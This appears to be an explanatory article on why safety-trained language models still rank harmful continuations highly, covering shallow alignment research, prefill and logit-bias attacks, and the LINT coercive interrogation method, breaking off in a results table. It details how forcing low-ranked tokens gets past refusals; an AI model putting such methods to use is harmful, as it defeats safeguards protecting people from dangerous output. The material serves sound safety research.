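# Harmful content in the token rankings of language models that refuse

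## How a model chooses tokens and what an interface shows

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train their public models to decline harmful requests, so these requests usually get a short refusal. But before writing each token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, including those that would begin an answer to the request. Someone who can see the resulting ranking and act on it can sometimes get the answer that the model declined to give. Whether this works depends on how the system turns scores into text and how much of that process the interface lets users see or control.

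### From scores to text

The vocabulary is a fixed list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put its size at 32,000 tokens for LLaMA, a model family from Meta, and at about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token on the list, its logit. A logit can be positive or negative and means little by itself; what counts is how far it lies above or below the others. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, here in the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it, with slightly simpler symbols:

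$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In this formula, z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. A very low logit therefore gives a very small probability, but never zero.

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, with invented logits:

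| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 82.9% | −0.19 | 56.3% |
| B | 3 | 11.2% | −2.19 | 20.7% |
| C | 2 | 4.1% | −3.19 | 12.6% |
| D | 1 | 1.5% | −4.19 | 7.6% |
| E | −1 | 0.2% | −6.19 | 2.8% |

For token A at T = 1, the numerator is e⁵, about 148.4, and the five exponentials add up to about 179.0, which gives a probability of 82.9%. The log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. At T = 1, the gaps between log probabilities equal the gaps between logits (A is 2 higher than B in both columns), so a complete list of log probabilities determines the logits except for one constant added to all of them.

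The decoder is the part of the software that uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Greedy decoding takes the top token every time, here A. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so B comes up about once in nine draws. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats greedy decoding as the extreme case of the same procedure, with all the probability on a single token. Raising the temperature, T, flattens the distribution but keeps the tokens in the same order. When T rises from 1 to 2, D's probability rises from 1.5% to 7.6%.

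Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With k = 3, the decoder would draw A, B or C with probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and D would never appear. D's logit would still be 1, because top-k sampling limits which tokens the decoder can pick without changing the model's ranking.

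Once the decoder has picked a token, the software appends it to the input and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. This loop is autoregressive decoding. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the request, y is a response of N tokens, and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so a different first token can change the rankings at every later position.

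### Three views of the same step

Suppose the model has just computed the five logits above and the decoder has greedily picked A. What the user learns depends on the interface:

| Output | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Plain text | A |
| Top-3 hard-label output | A, B, C |
| Top-3 soft-label output | A (−0.19), B (−2.19), C (−3.19) |

The hard-label output gives only the order, so a user could not tell this distribution from one in which A, B and C each had about a third of the probability. With the soft-label output, the user can tell the two apart and can also work out that the tokens below the cut have about 1.7% of the probability in total. D appears in neither list.

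OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a harmless example in which a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model assigned "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. Someone reading only the text output would have seen "Art", with no sign that "Sports" ranked second.

### A refusal is one path among many

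A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, continues a harmful question in whatever way its training data made likely. Safety training raises the probability of refusal tokens after such a question, which lowers the combined probability of all other tokens because the total must equal one. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for the tokens most affected by this change. It has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Alibaba, respond to harmful questions, then compares the probability of each token in the response with its probability under the base version of the same model. The paper calls the tokens with the largest gaps "safety tokens". Some of these gaps probably reflect changes unrelated to safety, since the Instruct version was also trained to hold a conversation.

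A model can still produce a continuation whose probability has been lowered. Suppose the five tokens are possible first tokens after a harmful request. A and B begin refusals, C could begin a refusal or an answer, D begins an answer, and E leads to nonsense. Refusal then has at least 94% of the probability, spread over more than one wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures refusal similarly, by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of stock refusals, which must undercount somewhat because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. Greedy decoding refuses every time. Sampling at T = 1 picks D 1.5% of the time, so the chance of getting D at least once in ten tries is 14%. At T = 2, that chance is 55%.

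Real models behave similarly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with at most 27 billion parameters. They collected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the sampled responses were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and did not refuse.

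If every prompt had carried the same 8% risk on every draw, more than half of them would have slipped at least once in ten draws. The slips therefore seem to cluster on certain prompts, though part of the 8% was incoherent text. The figures do not measure the rate of harmful answers, because many of the test prompts were harmless ones that a model might refuse by mistake, and a response that does not refuse may still contain nothing dangerous. They support the narrower claim that when a model's greedy output is a refusal, other continuations often have a fair probability too.

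### Seeing the alternatives and continuing from one

An interface can let users see the alternative tokens, as in the top-3 lists above. Separately, it can let them choose a token for the model to continue from, called a forced token.

Forcing works because the model is autoregressive. It computes each new ranking from the text so far, and a forced token becomes part of that text just as a chosen one would. If D replaces the A that the decoder chose, the model next ranks tokens by how likely they are to follow D.

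Some interfaces offer this openly, for good reasons. In prefix continuation, the user writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. DeepSeek's documentation page *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* gives an example in which the user opens the answer with the marker for a Python code block, so the model returns code. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* described the same feature as a way to skip preambles, fix an output format or keep a character consistent in role-play. A logit bias can have a similar effect. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to chosen logits before sampling. According to the page, a value near 100 should make the decoder pick that token exclusively. Users who run a model on their own machine can do all of this without anyone's permission.

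A user who can read the top-k list at every position of a refusal, but cannot change anything, cannot recover a hidden answer from the lists alone. The first list may include D, but the second contains the likely successors of A, the token the decoder picked, and each later list also depends on the tokens already chosen. The lists don't include the continuation of D because the model has not computed it. To get it, someone has to replace A with D and run the model again.

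Being able to continue is not enough either, because the user still has to know where to continue from. With 20 alternatives at each of ten positions, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, and many of them lead to another refusal or to gibberish. The first token is often a poor guide, because "I" can begin a refusal as easily as an offer to help. For this reason, the refusal detector of Howard and colleagues has to check the tokens after an "I". Forcing low-probability tokens can also make a response less fluent and relevant, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*.

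So an attacker also needs a way to find good alternatives. One way is to take candidates from the ranking and score them with a second program, as in coercive interrogation, the attack that forces low-ranked tokens at a few positions until a refusing model answers. A user with prefix continuation can instead guess a promising opening and type it in without ever seeing a ranking. A provider that hides its log probabilities but accepts prefixes therefore blocks only the first method.

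### Levels of access

By what the user can see, access falls into five levels, from most to least:

1. **Weights.** The user has the model's parameters, can compute everything below, and controls decoding entirely.
2. **Full logits.** The interface returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that did so in 2024, and used the case mainly as a first step towards more realistic ones.
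3. **Top-k with numbers.** The interface returns a soft-label list. OpenAI's reference allows up to 20 tokens per position with their log probabilities, though support varies by model.
4. **Top-k without numbers.** The user gets a hard-label list, in order. Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *On Large Language Models’ Resilience to Coercive Interrogation*, assume this level for their attacker, who sees no logits, weights or gradients.
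5. **Text only.** Under greedy decoding this amounts to a hard-label list with k = 1. Under sampling the user sees a random draw, which may not be the top token.

A user at one level can reconstruct what the levels below it would show. Only the first level automatically lets a user force a token and have the model continue from it. At the other levels this depends on the interface, and a text-only interface may accept a prefix when one that shows log probabilities does not.

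Users can also sometimes recover information that their level of access does not return directly. Carlini and colleagues recovered full logits from interfaces that returned only the top few log probabilities, by sending repeated queries with different logit biases. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the work. Even a user who sees only text can estimate token probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. A token with a probability of 1.5% will appear fairly soon, but one with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear.

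*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) had already drawn these distinctions for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of many categories. Its attacks altered pictures slightly so that the classifier gave a wrong label chosen by the attacker. When the attacker could see the probabilities of all categories, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and needed a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, the attack still worked on 90% of a smaller set of pictures, but took about 2.7 million queries. Withholding information greatly increased the number of queries needed but did not stop the attack. These figures do not apply to language models, where the attacker changes the output as the model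 generates it and not the input.

Papers use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access inconsistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count logits, log probabilities and control over the sampling method as grey-box access, between black-box access (querying the system and reading its outputs) and white-box access (full access to its internals). Yi and colleagues classify attacks that use logits as white-box. Zhang and colleagues call their ordered top-k lists black-box, and for Ilyas and colleagues a black box can return the probability of every category. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what an interface returns and accepts.

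### Attack success rate

Papers on these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. An attack that gets such answers to 30 out of 50 requests has a rate of 60%. A person or a program has to judge each answer from a language model, whereas Ilyas and colleagues only had to check whether the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted.

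A definition of the rate therefore has to specify both the judge and the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues report three versions of the rate on the same 50 questions. The first counts answers that two automatic classifiers both label toxic. The second counts questions for which the first attempt yields an answer that human readers accept as harmful and of high quality, and the third counts those for which at least one of five attempts does. The third can never be lower than the second, because its five attempts include the first one. With 50 questions, a single changed verdict moves any of these rates by two percentage points.

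## Why harmful answers stay in the ranking of a model that refuses

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, when it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Safety training comes afterwards and shifts probability towards refusals. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), safety training doesn't remove the ability to produce harmful text. The paper infers this from research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems to do more to change how often a model uses its existing skills than to add new ones. Other researchers have looked for the same effect directly, inside models and in their rankings.

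### What changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small early model from OpenAI. They found groups of weights that raise the probability of swear words and insults. They then trained the model on about 6,000 pairs of continuations, using direct preference optimization to make the nontoxic continuation in each pair more likely and the toxic one less likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

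Training hardly changed the weights. Those that promoted toxic words would still have done so if activated, but small changes spread across the layers now kept the model's internal state away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues could undo the training by making those weights easier to activate again. The rankings also changed only modestly. In three examples from the paper, a swear word ranked first before training. Afterwards it ranked third in two of them and fourth in the other, so a top-5 list would still have included it.

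GPT2-medium is tiny by current standards, and swearing takes no specialist knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence for a larger model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on 100 examples of harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights. Six updates could hardly have taught the model the subject matter of all the requests it now answered, so most of that knowledge must already have been in its weights.

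### How far into the answer the change reaches

Comparing an aligned model with its base version, token by token, shows where training has changed the ranking. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on 1,000 mostly ordinary requests. The aligned model wrote an answer to each request, and they checked where the base model ranked each token of the answer, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Most tokens outside the top three expressed style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the answer went on. In one answer about dogs, the base model's first choices included the breed "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the analysis on a model trained for mathematical and procedural reasoning and found a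 similar pattern, with the base model ranking 78.9% of tokens first and 5.5% outside its top three.

Qi and colleagues asked the same question about harmful requests. They call the pattern they found shallow alignment: safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same vocabulary:

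$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p_i is the probability that the aligned model gives token i, and q_i is the probability that the base model gives it. If the two models give every token the same probability, the divergence is 0. In the five-token example from the previous section, the aligned model gives A to E probabilities of 82.9%, 11.2%, 4.1%, 1.5% and 0.2%. If the base model gives them 10%, 10%, 30%, 45% and 5%, the divergence is about 1.63. Nearly all of it comes from A, the refusal token, which training has made eight times as likely.

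To measure this divergence at every position of a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its safety training undone, answer 330 harmful requests. They then fed each answer to the aligned and base versions of Llama-2 and of Google's Gemma, one token at a time, and compared the aligned and base rankings at each step. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, when the aligned models' predictions were close to those of the base models, which had no safety training.

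A second experiment suggests why a change at the opening is enough to make a model look safe. Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings to the base models and had GPT-4 judge whether the completed answers were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
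| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had already learned in pre-training that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply with the request. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely. A harmful opening likewise makes a harmful continuation more likely. When Qi and colleagues started the aligned models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens.

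### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues give two reasons, one for each common type of training. In supervised training, the model imitates example answers, and people don't naturally write examples that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's own answers. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the program hardly ever penalizes what would follow one.

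Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument that training changes the opening of a refusal a lot and the rest very little. Supervised training raises the correct next token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, the increase is proportional to 0.95. Ten tokens later, with the refusal well under way, the base model may give the correct token a probability of 98%, and the increase is proportional to only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised training and for direct preference optimization, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point.

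Real models only partly fit this argument. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for free text, where many wordings are possible, but training still pushes on later tokens with a strength of about 0.5. So the argument explains why training affects the opening most, but it doesn't imply that later positions stay unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to training signals that weaken as the answer goes on.

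A measurement in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) fits this milder reading. The paper scores how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. For positions 20 to 100, the mean score was 3.3 under standard preference training and 9.0 under a method designed to reach deeper into the answer. Standard training therefore had some effect well past the opening, though a much weaker one than the other method.

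The weakness also doesn't depend on left-to-right writing. Diffusion language models fill in an answer's tokens over several passes and in any order. *A2D* (2025) compared aligned and base versions of such models and found that they diverged most in the early steps of generation, whatever order the model used. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a left-to-right model's refusal and found that the model could continue the passage even after a long stretch of refusing. They conclude that depth is only part of the problem, because a model tends to continue whatever text it has most recently begun.

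### The top-five measurement

In *JULI*, a paper on an attack that uses log probabilities, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) paired 100 harmful requests with harmful responses and checked where several aligned models ranked each token of the response. For several of the models, more than 85% of the tokens were in the top five. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model that refuses can still leak its knowledge of the answer.

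The average is easy to over-interpret because the procedure supplies the request and all the earlier tokens of the harmful response before scoring each position. When the model ranks the 50th token, for example, someone else has already written the first 49. Only one ranking per response comes right after the request, when the model is about to refuse. In a 200-token response, the first five tokens make up 2.5% of the positions, so safety training could push all five far down the ranking and barely change the average.

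Many of the tokens are also easy to predict, including function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, and the later pieces of words that have already begun. If half the tokens were of this sort and 98% of them fell in the top five, the overall figure would reach 85% even if only 72% of the other half, which contains whatever is dangerous in the response, fell in the top five.

As a rough baseline, Lin and colleagues found that 92.2% of an aligned model's tokens were in the base model's top three for mostly ordinary requests. That text was easier to predict because a close relative of the base model had written it. Compared with that baseline, a top-five hit rate of 85% for text from an outside source seems consistent with the aligned model simply predicting prose as usual. A sharper test would be to run the same harmful responses through the base versions of the same models and compare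 the hit rates.

The measurement does support the narrower claim that, once a harmful response has begun, the aligned model ranks most of the response's tokens high enough to appear in an interface that shows five alternatives. Qi and colleagues' divergence curves also support this. About 30 tokens of a 200-token response still fall outside the top five, so nobody could reassemble that exact text from top-five lists, but a different wording of the same content would be enough for an attacker.

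### Where refusal and answer part ways

If an aligned model predicts harmful text almost normally once that text has begun, steering the model should require large changes at only a few positions. *JULI* tests this with an attack in which a small add-on program adjusts the target model's log probabilities. The paper measures the KL divergence between the original and adjusted distributions at every token of 100 responses. The divergence was small at most positions, and the few large values typically fell at the beginnings of sentences. In the paper's example, the adjustment replaced the first token, which usually opens a refusal, with one that opens an agreement.

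Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, used an attack called BlindBias on two newer models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-32B, and again found that most positions changed little and a few changed a great deal. The two results are not fully independent, since the papers share a lead author and BlindBias reuses the add-on from *JULI*. Both results also show where the add-on intervened, which may not be exactly where safety training changed the model. Still, Zhang and colleagues, whose coercive interrogation forces tokens without an add-on, needed only about three forced choices on average for an answer of more than 200 tokens.

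Such turning points naturally occur at the start of a sentence. Grammar and topic leave few reasonable next tokens in the middle of a sentence, but at the start of a new one the model could give the next step, add a warning or go back to refusing. Safety training can change which of these is most likely.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often returned to refusal or drifted to harmless text partway through a forced answer. This also qualifies the idea that safety training affects only the first few tokens, since there would then be no particular reason to expect these shifts later in the answer.

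### The arithmetic of forcing

Suppose a harmful answer of 200 tokens has three turning points. At the first, the token that leads to the answer has a probability of 0.0005. At each of the other two, given everything before it, the needed token has a probability of 0.01. Suppose too that the remaining 197 tokens follow without difficulty, so that their probabilities can count as 1. The chance that ordinary sampling passes all three points is

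$$0.0005 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00000005$$

or one in 20 million. Someone who can force tokens, and who knows which ones to force, gets past the same three points with three choices.

An attacker who doesn't know the right tokens can still find them with a short search. At most 2,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0005 or more, because the total would otherwise exceed one. The first needed token therefore ranks 2,000th at worst, and by the same reasoning each of the others ranks 100th at worst. An attacker who finds each token before searching for the next has to check at most 2,000 + 100 + 100 = 2,200 candidates. An attacker who relies on sampling has to get all three right in the same run, so the numbers multiply to 2,000 × 100 × 100 = 20 million.

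The saving depends on the attacker recognizing a good candidate at each point. If the attacker could judge only finished answers, the numbers would multiply again. The figure of one in 20 million is the chance of sampling one particular harmful answer. Real models can open and word such an answer in many ways, so the chance of sampling some harmful answer is higher.

The example also shows why refusals are hard to see in the average log probability of a whole answer. The three turning points have log probabilities of about −7.6, −4.6 and −4.6, which add up to −16.8, or only −0.08 per token over 200 tokens. A model can make an answer extremely unlikely as a whole while ranking nearly every token in it first.

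### Newer models and reasoning models

Qi and colleagues worked with models from 2023 and 2024. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They supplied openings of 23 types, in five versions each, to open-weight models from six providers, using 179 clearly harmful requests. Counting a request as a success if at least one opening worked, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. It was still 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

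One of these results suggests that safety training now affects somewhat more than the first few tokens. Across six recent models and configurations, starting the answer with a general expression of willingness succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, while starting with one that named the subject succeeded on 47.1%. More elaborate openings did better still. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, any agreeable opening should have worked about equally well.

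*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of harmful text supplied. With 25 tokens, the refusal rates of several open-weight models fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test checked the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, so it would miss a model that changed the subject without refusing.

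The same paper found that models that had stopped refusing still held information about harm. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's internal state at that point. From that state, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker also brought refusals back. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. So a harmful token can rank first while the model's internal state still marks the text as harmful. Refusal seems to depend heavily on the model being at the start of a turn.

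Reasoning models write out their reasoning before their final answer, so refusal can arise in more places. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which the outcome is settled. They took prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, cut off its reasoning after each sentence, and let it continue ten times from there. For a small model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often decided the outcome. Even when two first sentences meant nearly the same thing, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. This is the same shallow alignment, at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

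Struppek and colleagues saw a related difference in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Openings placed in its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, but openings placed directly in the final answer, with the reasoning left empty, succeeded on at least 99%. The extra protection apparently came from the reasoning, and the ranking of answer tokens was as permissive as in other models. Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these as successful attacks, since a user who can read the reasoning has the content.

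A reasoning model's tendency to refuse can also fail to carry over from its reasoning into its answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score, computed from internal states, in several reasoning models with partial safety training. During the reasoning, the score was about as high as in well-aligned models that don't reason, but it dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a training method that can avoid shallow alignment in reasoning models. After this training, divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, and stays low on general prompts.

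### Knowledge or fluent invention

A forced answer may be false, because a language model ranks tokens for any text it receives, whether or not it has the relevant facts. If someone asks for the capital of an invented country and forces the answer to begin "The capital is", the model will probably supply a plausible name, even though no such name was stored in it beforehand. Similarly, a model forced to begin a list of instructions will likely continue the list, and some of the items may be guesses.

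Zhang and colleagues assume in their attack scenario that the model knows the correct answer. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers they obtained were correct, which would have required specialists in sensitive fields. They expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

That expectation has some support. In *JULI*, the add-on's adjustments produced gibberish when they were not added to the target model's own scores, so the coherent content must have come mainly from the target. Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests that an aligned model's factual content comes from pre-training, and safety training seems to preserve most of it. Neither result shows that any particular forced answer is correct.

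Struppek and colleagues also tested how forcing affects accuracy on harmless problems. GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning stage left empty, scored 10 to 54 percentage points below its 96.2% baseline on a mathematics test for almost all types of opening. The Qwen3-Next models, which kept their reasoning, lost little or no accuracy with most openings. Forcing doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, then, but an attack that skips the reasoning may both get past the refusal and reduce the quality of the answer. That loss would matter less for requests that need only recalled facts, like most of those in the study, than for requests that require reasoning.

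How much accuracy matters depends on the harm. Fluent insults and propaganda can do damage without containing any correct facts. Technical instructions are dangerous mainly if they work, and a token's high rank shows only that it is a likely continuation, not that the instructions work.

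## Coercive interrogation, the attack that forces low-ranked tokens

Getting past a refusal by forcing a few tokens takes little effort only if the attacker can recognize a good candidate at each turning point. *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces LINT, short for "LLM interrogation", a program that does this automatically, and calls the attack coercive interrogation. Ordinary jailbreak prompts reword or wrap a harmful request until the model agrees to answer it, which the paper likens to delicate questioning. LINT sends the request unchanged and interferes with the answer while the model is writing it.

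Zhang and colleagues published a revised version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The preprint assumes the attacker can see the model's logits, while the revised version requires only top-k hard-label output. The method stayed the same. LINT uses the ranking to choose which tokens to try and then evaluates the resulting sentences, so it needed only the tokens' order. To force a token in an open-weight model, LINT changes the decoding directly. With a commercial interface, it resubmits the text with the new token at the end.

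The preprint focuses on the danger that a model may have absorbed obscure harmful knowledge in training, while the revised version puts more emphasis on the danger that a model can gather material and write fraudulent or inflammatory text faster than a person.

### The loop

LINT starts from an ordinary refusal and repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes the highest-ranked tokens for the first position of the refusal, up to 1,000 of them in the main experiments, and has the model write one sentence from each.
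2. A scoring program picks the sentence that complies best with the request.
3. LINT puts that sentence into the answer and lets the model carry on freely to the end of its response.
4. It looks for the sentence at which the response turns to refusal or harmless text, deletes everything from there on, and goes back to step 1 at that position.

The cycle ends when the whole response complies with the request.

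LINT forces a single token each time but judges a whole sentence. It can handle an ambiguous first token such as "I" because a complete sentence usually shows whether the model is refusing.

LINT settles each point before searching the next, so the numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying. With 1,000 candidates at each of three points, the model still has to write 3,000 sentences for one answer (about 60,000 tokens if a sentence averages 20), but it can write the candidates for one point in parallel. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) later turned this kind of search into a formal test of whether a model has any harmful response more probable than a chosen threshold.

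### Choosing the most compliant sentence

The scoring program has to recognize compliance in a single sentence, often before the answer has got to anything harmful. A harmless example shows why this is hard. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the endings of mystery stories, and a user asks how one of them ends. The model's ranking leads to these four sentences, from highest to lowest:

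| Candidate sentence | Passes a filter for refusal words? | Gives away the ending by itself? | Suggests the speaker is explaining the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss the ending." | No | No | No |
| "Reading the book yourself is much more fun." | Yes | No | No |
| "It all comes down to the piano in the hotel lobby." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The gardener says 'I am sorry' and returns the necklace." | No | Yes | Yes |

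A filter that removes sentences containing words such as "sorry" and "can't" would discard the fourth sentence, which answers the question, and keep the second, which is a polite refusal. A classifier that checks for spoilers one sentence at a time would miss the third, although it is a good start to an explanation. Harmful answers raise the same two problems, because models can refuse without negative words and the first step of a set of harmful instructions often looks harmless on its own.

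Zhang and colleagues instead use textual entailment, a standard task in language processing. A text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would generally conclude that the hypothesis is likely true. LINT turns each candidate into a short text in which one person says that sentence to another. It turns the request into the hypothesis that the speaker is showing the listener what the request asks for. In simplified notation, the chosen sentence is

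$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k \in K} E(H_X, T_k)$$

where K is the set of candidates, T_k is the text built from candidate k, and H_X is the hypothesis built from the request X. E is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the text supports the hypothesis. In the example, the two refusals should score low and the other two sentences high.

An existing entailment model supplies the score. It was trained on general text, so it needs no examples of harmful content and can handle subjects missing from the training data of a toxicity classifier (a program that scores how harmful a text is). Zhang and colleagues claim only that it does better than the simple alternatives. The score measures only compliance. A sentence that confidently starts a false explanation can score as well as one that starts a true one, so the selection step doesn't protect against invented answers.

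### Finding the intervention point

LINT must also judge where a response stopped complying. Models under interrogation often stop complying without openly refusing. They may add a warning that contradicts what they have just written, or reinterpret the request as something innocent and answer that.

Zhang and colleagues define the intervention point by cutting the response in two. For a response of n sentences, the prefix P(i) consists of sentences 1 to i, and the suffix S(i) of sentences i to n. A classifier M labels any piece of text as toxic or benign. The intervention point is the smallest i for which

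$$M(P(i-1)) = \text{toxic} \quad \text{and} \quad M(S(i)) = \text{benign}$$

In the mystery example, "toxic" means that the text gives away part of the ending. Suppose the model, after a forced start, writes five sentences:

| i | Sentence i | Do the sentences before i give it away? | Do sentences i to 5 give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The story takes place in a seaside hotel." | No | Yes |
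| 2 | "The missing necklace is inside the piano." | No | Yes |
| 3 | "The gardener hid it there." | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | "But mysteries are better without spoilers." | Yes | No |
| 5 | "Would you like some reading tips?" | Yes | No |

Sentences 4 and 5 both meet the condition, so the intervention point is sentence 4, the earlier of the two. LINT keeps the first three sentences and searches for another way to begin the fourth. The original refusal doesn't fit the formula, since nothing toxic comes before it, but LINT treats it as the first intervention point.

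Two simpler methods had failed. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model the whole response and asked it to find the turning point, it refused because part of the text was harmful. They also had a classifier label each sentence separately, but the labels were unstable because sentences that each look harmless can be harmful together.

Cutting the response in two avoids both problems, assuming a response changes from harmful to harmless at most once. Zhang and colleagues report that harmful and harmless text never alternate. If a model did write a harmful passage, then a warning, then more harmful text, the suffix starting at the warning would still count as toxic, and LINT would leave the warning in the answer.

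LINT uses the target model itself as the classifier M, prompting it in a separate session to judge whether a piece of text is toxic. The attack therefore relies on the model's ability to recognize harm, which the forced answer has not removed. Zhang and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama 2 as judges of one another's responses, and each size was easiest to attack when it was its own judge. The two smaller models could also guide a successful attack on the largest, though the attack might then need more forced tokens. The largest model was not much help in attacking the smaller two. A judge's general language ability therefore seems to matter less than whether it is the same model as the target.

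### Results on five models

The main experiment used five open-weight models from 2023 and 50 harmful requests from that year's Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find prompts that make models misbehave. The organizers had picked many of the requests because early jailbreaks had failed on them.

| Model | Success in one round | Success in five rounds | Mean forced choices | Mean lowest rank |
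|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 44 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3.0 | 324 |
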